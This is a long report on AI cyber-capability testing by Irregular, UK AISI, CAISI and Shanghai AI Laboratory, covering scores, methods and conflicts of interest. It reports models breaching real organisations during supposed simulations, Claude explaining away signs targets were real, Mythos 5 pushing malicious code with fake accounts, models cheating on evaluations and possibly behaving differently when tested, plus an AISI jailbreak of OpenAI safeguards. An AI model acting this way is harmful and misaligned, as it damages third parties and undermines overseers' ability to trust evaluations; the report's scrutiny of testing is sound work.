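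After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during what were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic named Irregular as the partner whose test environments were involved. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had known about the open connection. It said that both could have checked more carefully, and that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

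Three other developers also acknowledged incidents. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI called Irregular one of its outside testing partners and blamed a misconfigured test environment. Meta said that it had learned of its incident from Irregular and was still investigating, according to Globes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 September that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during tests in May. The link between Google's case and Irregular comes from Irregular itself, which confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue.

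Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It wrote that one partner had built the tests in all four incidents. METR agreed to investigate, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

In August Irregular published its own account, which focused on one exercise. Its engineers had invented a company name for the target without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. Because the environment had internet access, some models attacked the real organisation. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It also said the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' later disclosures were not materially separate incidents.

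That description does not fit everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic wrote that its three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one depended on the matching name. The open internet connection may well be the common cause, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objecting that a shared cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that an outsider could not check anything in the post, which gave no total number of incidents. AISI had reported that same month on unsanctioned activity in its own tests and given the number of incidents, the models and the times of detection.

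Irregular probably stayed quiet for commercial reasons. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that a spokesperson declined to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. By its later account, Irregular had told the affected developers in late July, so it already knew about Google. Its August post said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google confirmed its involvement only weeks later. Customer confidentiality may have prevented Irregular from naming Google. Even so, the public learned of the problem only as each customer disclosed it, and Google's disclosure came seven weeks after Anthropic's.

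### One supplier, four customers

Constantin usefully distinguished four developers losing control of four models, which would be evidence about the models, from one faulty test environment, which is a problem of managing a supplier. Anthropic's later analysis makes the models look worse than this suggests, since it found that Claude had been reckless and had explained away signs that its targets were real. But the open connection was a testing mistake, and it affected competing developers because they had bought from the same company.

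When several developers use the same supplier's tests, a fault in those tests can distort all their scores. Suppose a fault makes one task in ten unsolvable. A model that would have solved 60% of the tasks scores 54%, and a competitor that would have solved 50% scores 45%. The ranking stays the same, but if a company's safety rules require extra precautions at 55%, the first model no longer triggers them. Comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal the fault, because it lowered both. Someone who reads four developers' reports might think they provide four separate pieces of evidence when all of them rely on one company's tasks.

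Something like this may have happened on a small scale. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real systems after having trouble reaching its simulated target, and in another after failing to reach it at all. If a target is out of reach, a failed run is weak evidence of the model's ability. The breaches themselves were far too rare to move an average, with six runs in the first three incidents. The open connection could have affected more runs, since a model with internet access can look things up even when it attacks nobody. Neither Irregular's August post nor Anthropic's July report says whether either company corrected any scores.

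*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for security buyers, argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether its own tests ran on a faulty set-up. The evaluator would have to keep a record of each run's configuration and who approved it. These records would also help outside readers if the developers published them.

In response, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking partners to follow new practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked that tests have no internet access by default and that prompts state which systems are in scope. It also asked partners to monitor runs as they happen and confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution.

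These precautions are sensible, but they give the developer more influence over how outsiders test its models, and they could change what the tests measure. Irregular says some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions if the evaluator can reliably stop a run that strays. The requirement that every challenge have a solution is harder to reconcile with FrontierCyber, whose challenges have no known solution when Irregular creates them. According to The Indian Express, Irregular also sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try. Anthropic requires solutions because models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it, which is how some of the real attacks began.

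Customers who are unhappy with Irregular have few alternatives. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian account of CNBC's reporting, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, who names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as among the few organisations able to test leading models' security at the highest level. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Irregular is not on that list, but the agreements cover models' behaviour and safeguards, so they do not replace a supplier of hacking tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both said after the incidents that they were still working with Irregular.

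## The UK AI Security Institute: a government tester that relies on developers for access

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike Irregular, XBOW and Bugcrowd, AISI has no customers and no tool to advertise, so it earns nothing when one company's model beats another's. But it can test unreleased models only if developers share them. Private companies also help build its tasks, and it is part of a government with its own plans for AI.

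AISI has described its role in two ways that are in tension. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), it argued that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including in their choice of which risks to test. It also wanted to be a "constructive partner" to developers, who could use its findings to improve their safeguards, but that partnership depends on developers continuing to give it access. AISI declined to certify models as safe because it thought the science was too young for any evaluator to do so.

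### Access by agreement

Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreement with the institute as voluntary, and AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI the same way that month. AISI has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for technology, told The Times that the government would make the voluntary agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. OpenAI still described its agreement as voluntary seven months later.

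A developer that shares a model voluntarily also influences when the test happens and which version AISI tests. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language account that draws partly on other summaries, dates AISI's test of a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI estimated in 2024 that even its lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and that its most thorough takes several weeks. AISI may have had GPT-6.2 Astra for longer than those four days, but a test that finishes just before a launch leaves little time for anyone to act on the results.

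AISI also depends on developers when it tests safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how effective the final set-up was. AISI still published an embarrassing finding about a company whose cooperation it needs, which is good evidence of independence.

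### Contractors, publication and the government

Irregular built AISI's advanced puzzles with the institute and Crystal Peak Security. It also publishes assessments of OpenAI's models, such as *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped design and build AISI's cyber ranges. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI and prints AISI's thanks as an endorsement. If a developer bought similar ranges and trained its models on them, the models would have practised on something close to AISI's tests. Nothing indicates that this has happened, but the risk exists because AISI hires from a small industry.

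AISI describes its methods in detail, including token budgets, numbers of runs and the ways its networks differ from real ones, but it reveals less about its dealings with developers. Its reports on Mythos Preview and on open-weight models don't state whether a developer may read a draft, ask for changes or hold back a result. No one has shown that a developer blocked an AISI finding, but a blocked finding would be hard to notice because readers might not know the test had taken place.

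AISI also decides when to publish. In 2025 it measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, but it published no analysis of the gap until July 2026.

The government's interests are harder to link to any particular score. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes AISI as central to Britain's AI strategy. Google DeepMind, one of the developers AISI works with, has its headquarters in London. Transformer interpreted AISI's 2025 name change, from "safety" to "security", as mostly an attempt to please the Trump administration. When Kyle promised a testing law, he said he was confident Trump would not oppose it, so the government was considering American opinion when it discussed AISI's powers.

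Good relations with Washington and the AI companies give the government a reason to avoid embarrassing American developers, but alarming results can help the government too. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had brought the world to a "tipping point" and that he wanted a global agreement. AISI published its most alarming cyber result the next day. The timing may be a coincidence, and AISI had finished the November tests more than two weeks earlier.

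### The puzzles

When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its suite had 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels. It defines the levels by the people who could solve the tasks:

- Technical non-expert: someone with a technical background but limited knowledge of security.
- Apprentice: roughly one to three years of security experience.
- Practitioner: three to ten years.
- Expert: ten years or more.

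The Decoder reports that leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. Only the expert tasks still separate the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on these, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

AISI considered the difference between the top two to be within the margin of error, and a rough calculation agrees. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Treating the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

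√(0.714 × 0.286 / 105 + 0.686 × 0.314 / 105) ≈ 0.063,

or about six points, more than twice the gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together.

Earlier that month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported a higher score of 73% on expert tasks, which would have put Anthropic's model first. The Decoder's account doesn't explain the change to 68.6%. AISI may have rerun some tasks, corrected the grading or changed the task set. The change reversed the order of the two models, although neither company had released anything new.

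In July AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Neither its April report on Mythos Preview nor The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 test explains how such attempts were scored.

### Two simulated networks

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company, has around 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both simulations, a model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

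| Range and round | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, April | none | none |
| Cooling Tower, May | 3 of 10 (newer version) | no completion reported |

The April results are too close to rank the models. Even the May result on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get six or more of those nine about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result adds some support for Anthropic's lead, since no model had completed it before.

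Anthropic gained from having its newer version tested. AISI said its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, so a developer that supplies an improved version between rounds of testing can get better results without announcing a new product.

In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the Cooling Tower range, before they reached the industrial equipment. The test therefore didn't measure whether they could attack industrial systems, though someone who read only the score might conclude that they couldn't.

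### How one setup can favour one developer

AISI gives every model the same token cap and the same simple harness, but this can still help one developer more than another.

Under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time as well. Anthropic's lead on these tasks therefore came from the cap. The lead may reflect greater token efficiency, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 lacked the skill to solve the sixth task.

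AISI also found that recent models gain more from bigger budgets than older ones do, so a low limit understates the newest models' lead over their predecessors. That would benefit a developer with an older model on the market.

Giving each model the same number of tokens doesn't equalize cost, just as giving each the same number of turns didn't on ExploitBench. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help only if a model succeeds some of the time, and DeepSeek's model did poorly on The Last Ones. Still, a cap in dollars would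 have been much more favorable to the Chinese models than a cap in tokens.

That report, from July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed models it matches.

On 70 of AISI's puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier in February. On the range The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI trusts the puzzle estimate more because it has many puzzles and few ranges. In 2025, AISI's internal tests put the lag at six to ten months.

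AISI wrote that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do at their best, because it didn't tune its methods for them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on hacking tasks, while customers of a closed model can do so only if the developer offers such training. In 2024, AISI listed further training among its ways of bringing out a model's full ability, but apparently didn't use it here, so "slightly" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

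This makes the American closed models look further ahead and suggests that defenders have more time to prepare. For a body that advises on security, overestimating that time is worse than underestimating it. However, AISI reran the closed comparison models on all 96 tasks then in its suite, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same ones. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the low cap.

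GLM-5.2 matched models from February, but not Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which came out in April and were the biggest recent advance. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. It published the estimate before testing Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's testers.

### Zero Energy

After the first Mythos Preview test, AISI wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it promised harder ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing a new range called Zero Energy. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. Diario TI, citing another summary, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

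The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of user accounts. It also has protections that real companies use, such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The model starts on one machine without passwords and must gain administrator control of the research section. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weaknesses.

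AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

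AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian. The five hours in many headlines was the time of the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, and a typical run took three times as long.

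Zero Energy was saturated on first use. It sharply distinguishes the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can distinguish the two Astra models only by time and cost. The costs are calculated from OpenAI's public prices, so part of that comparison depends on what OpenAI chooses to charge.

AISI and the NCSC listed many caveats, most of which suggest that the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection. AISI had switched off one family of Windows protections because it worked badly on simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

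The most important caveat is that AISI misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine instead of having to break into outward-facing systems first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models unintentionally began "from a position of assumed compromise". They still had no passwords. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

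AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved them. That is fair about the models' general ability, but not about the original question of whether a model could break into this network from outside, because the router error removed part of that task. If all three models started from the same position, the error probably doesn't explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, though perhaps only the stronger models noticed the opening and used it.

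Only AISI and those it chose to involve could inspect the range before publication, and the NCSC's reviewers worked for the same government. They all missed the error. AISI later found and published it, as it had published the incident in its July tests. AISI deserves credit for that, but readers still depend on it to report its own mistakes.

All three models in the table belong to OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models later, and until then no one knows how they would do. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the results showed the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But AISI reported no attempt by Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so the magazine compared the Astra models' success on a harder test with Mythos Preview's success on an easier one. The Astra models may well be stronger, but this test hasn't shown it.

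The NCSC's conclusions were more careful. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Based on the result and AISI's lag estimate, he also expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. He gave the lag as four to six months, while AISI's July report had said four to seven. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AISI's range gives January to April 2027, assuming the lag holds after a large jump, which AISI had declined to predict.

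### Disagreement over Mythos 5

Anthropic and AISI have also drawn different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. In AISI's July tests, seven models made 122 attempts on ranges with real internet access. They took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In one run, it submitted malicious code to an unconnected developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

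Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they had recognised that they were being tested.

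Anthropic's explanation reflects well on its own work. AISI's is less flattering to Anthropic, but AISI also had something at stake because some of its puzzles were faulty. The instructions for those puzzles prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of ten such runs.

The disagreement matters for capability scores as well as behaviour. If models can recognise a test, they might also hold back in a hacking evaluation, and a low score would be weaker evidence of what they can do. AISI has since cut internet access in its capture-the-flag tests, and METR is to review the incident independently.

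## The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart and an office of the US Commerce Department, has a more direct national stake in its results. It cooperates with American AI developers and also grades the Chinese models that compete with theirs. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was well behind the best American models at hacking. The commerce secretary presented the finding as a national success.

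### The mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025 as the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

The Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of evaluating AI from the US and from rivals such as China, and also of promoting American interests. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. It assesses "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and works to ensure US dominance of international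 AI standards. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Trump's AI Action Plan added an instruction to collaborate with leading American developers.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that in September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and CAISI, which had already published its assessments of Chinese models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the list of duties is almost the same as before and still includes the word "adversary".

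### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and then Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking's hacking ability on two public benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench (which uses publicly catalogued flaws). Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of Cybench and 50.5% of CVE-Bench, compared with 73.5% and 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

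The size of the gap between US and Chinese models depended on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4 led Kimi K2 Thinking by 16 points on CVE-Bench but only 7 on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on CVE-Bench and lost to it on Cybench. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That slightly understated its progress, since it gained 14 points on CVE-Bench, though none on Cybench.

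CAISI also counted downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking and measured how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English). Neither measurement concerns hacking, but CAISI's mandate also covers adoption and foreign influence.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Transformer, DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, so the company and the US government agreed that it trailed.

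*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives the fullest account of CAISI's method. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the test. It used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check for configuration errors. In mathematics it used Z.ai's prompt; scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who wanted a Chinese model to look weak could have skipped any of these steps.

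All the models ran in the same generic harness, from the open-source Inspect software that AISI develops. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters off but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. That could have held GLM-5.2 back, because anyone who downloads it can strip those refusals out. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI's cyber scores were as follows, in percent:

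| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive (hard capture-the-flag tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, which comes from the grading of human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

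P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates all the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time.

On this scale GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at hacking, as it did on AISI's unpublished puzzles. The agreement between the two tests is good evidence that CAISI's loyalties didn't distort the result. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. It therefore reported that the Chinese model was closer to the American frontier in hacking than in general, a finding that an office wanting only to reassure Washington would not have chosen.

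### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. They tested the model on ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's public test of writing exploits against Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones, AISI's private simulation of a 32-step attack on a company. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the exact ExploitBench percentages from the institutes' chart.

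| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full completions | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the zero in the second row. A model with a 7% chance of fully exploiting each flaw would fail on all 41 only about 5% of the time, and the leading models succeeded on nearly half.

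The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones showed it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. It attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The American models also ran without the external filters that their public versions have, so the table compares the models' abilities, not the help an ordinary user could get from each.

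UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and said Kimi K3's hosting arrangements had restricted them to a selective set of tests. Kimi K3's aggregate cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores used more tasks in more areas, so its margin of error was wider. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that exploit-writing is Kimi K3's weakest cyber skill, in which case the score would understate its general hacking ability.

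UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading American models in the text, although the size of the gap depends on which models they chose. The pair cannot be Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because CAISI's scores for them average 49%. Newer models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would fit, since Z.ai's table puts both within two points of the unnamed pair's 76.2% average. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind that pair but only 8.5 behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. The 8.5-point gap is less exact, because GLM-5.2's score differed between the two reports (21.4% and 24.4%) without explanation.

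CAISI had named an older American model with hacking ability similar to GLM-5.2's. It named no such match for Kimi K3, so defenders could learn from that assessment how far ahead the best models were, but not how long they had until open models caught up.

### The token limit

The institutes capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Some users object that this cap would understate Kimi K3's ability because the model uses far more tokens than others.

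The objection depends on how the testers count tokens. In a long task, a model rereads its earlier work at each step, and AISI's cap seems to count that text in full. AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at $85, or $0.85 per million tokens. Opus models cost around $5 per million tokens of new input, so most of the 100 million must be text the model had already processed, which developers charge much less for.

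CAISI counts differently on its own benchmarks:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose a model writes 1 million tokens, reads 2 million tokens of new text and repeatedly rereads earlier text, for another 97 million tokens. The total of 100 million reaches AISI's cap, but under CAISI's formula it counts as only about 3.4 million.

A raw cap puts wordy models at a disadvantage because a model reprocesses everything it has written at each step. If a model writes w tokens per step and nothing trims the record, the reprocessing adds up to roughly w × n² / 2 tokens after n steps. A model that writes twice as much per step therefore reaches the cap after about 30% fewer steps.

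This could have held Kimi K3 back on The Last Ones. The assessment doesn't report whether Kimi K3's unfinished attempts ran out of tokens or got stuck. GLM-5.2 clearly got stuck. AISI reported that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but stalled after step 11.

The token cap can't explain the gap on ExploitBench, however, because the limit there was 300 messages of any length. Kimi K3 was also further behind there, scoring 42% of the leaders' average, than on The Last Ones, where it got 60% as far.

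### Private tasks

No Chinese developer can inspect The Last Ones for faulty steps. American developers can't download it either, but they have working relationships with AISI, and Moonshot probably doesn't.

In this evaluation, the Chinese model fared better on the private test than on the public one. The cyber benchmarks CAISI used on GLM-5.2 were also all public, including CTF-Archive, which it built from a university's published puzzles. Moonshot or Z.ai could run those tests itself if it doubted the results. Z.ai seems to have accepted them, because the table it published with GLM-5.3 gives Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 the same ExploitBench scores as the governments did, to the decimal.

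The objection is stronger in software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. CAISI cited an uncontaminated benchmark of its own to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Contamination could well explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but PortBench may also be harder or test skills that American developers emphasise, and only CAISI can inspect it.

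Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which has built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, the usual argument for keeping tests secret.

### A national victory

Responding to the Kimi K3 assessment on social media, Lutnick wrote that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited the country's lead to "the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen". He attributed the report to CAISI alone, although Britain had co-written it. He did not mention that it was preliminary or that Kimi K3 had completed a whole simulated attack.

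The secretary posted after the tests, so he could not have changed the scores. But CAISI's staff now know how he likes to use their work, and they decide which models to assess and how to summarise the results. In August, three weeks after the assessment, Z.ai claimed 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. By mid-November, NIST's news list showed no evaluation of a Chinese model after Kimi K3. There may be an ordinary reason, such as a lack of staff, but the official account still described a wide gap between US and Chinese models while a Chinese developer was reporting a narrower one.

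Other American politicians would prefer an alarming result. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and good enough. Their report lists the models' "near-frontier performance" among the reasons for adoption. The two committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Kimi K3 assessment supports both Lutnick's account and theirs, which suggests that CAISI did not write it to suit either.

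The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates the think tank's report into Chinese, and its introduction argues that claims about such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. The deadline could also make the assessments less accurate, because a rushed test usually underestimates a model. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and still had to leave tests out.

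British participation partly addresses the worry about national interest. AISI built The Last Ones and had already used it, and its result agrees with the one from ExploitBench. But Britain is an American ally with its own reasons to please Washington, and AISI works with the same American developers. A tester from a country with the opposite interest would be a better check.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

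In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, assessed eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one French one for seven kinds of risk. It sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions, and crossing a "red line" means the developer should stop development or deployment.

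The cyber evaluation had two parts, capture-the-flag tasks and a test of whether a model could go from analysing a flaw to producing a working exploit. No model crossed the yellow line in either part, but the laboratory found that newer models had worse safety scores on cyber offence.

The laboratory tested whether models were dangerous in absolute terms and did not rank countries. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 but left out some of the strongest American models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were both on sale before testing ended on 10 July 2025. Its clean result for American models is therefore weaker than it looks. If the laboratory had wanted to make American AI look dangerous, it would have had good reason to include the stronger models.

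The laboratory's general ability tests also put American models ahead, as CAISI's did. On the two benchmarks it classed as agentic, o4-mini scored 61.2% and 62.9%, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best Chinese model on both, scored 50.3% and 47.9%. These benchmarks measured the ability to work through long tasks rather than hacking, and a Chinese institute published the scores. The laboratory also ran some of its evaluations in AISI's Inspect software, so Chinese, British and American testers use some of the same tools.

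### The Vals comparison

In November 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a much smaller gap. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency retelling a WIRED story, reports that Vals built two simulated company networks. In the first scenario, the model had to get in through a public website. In the second, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another.

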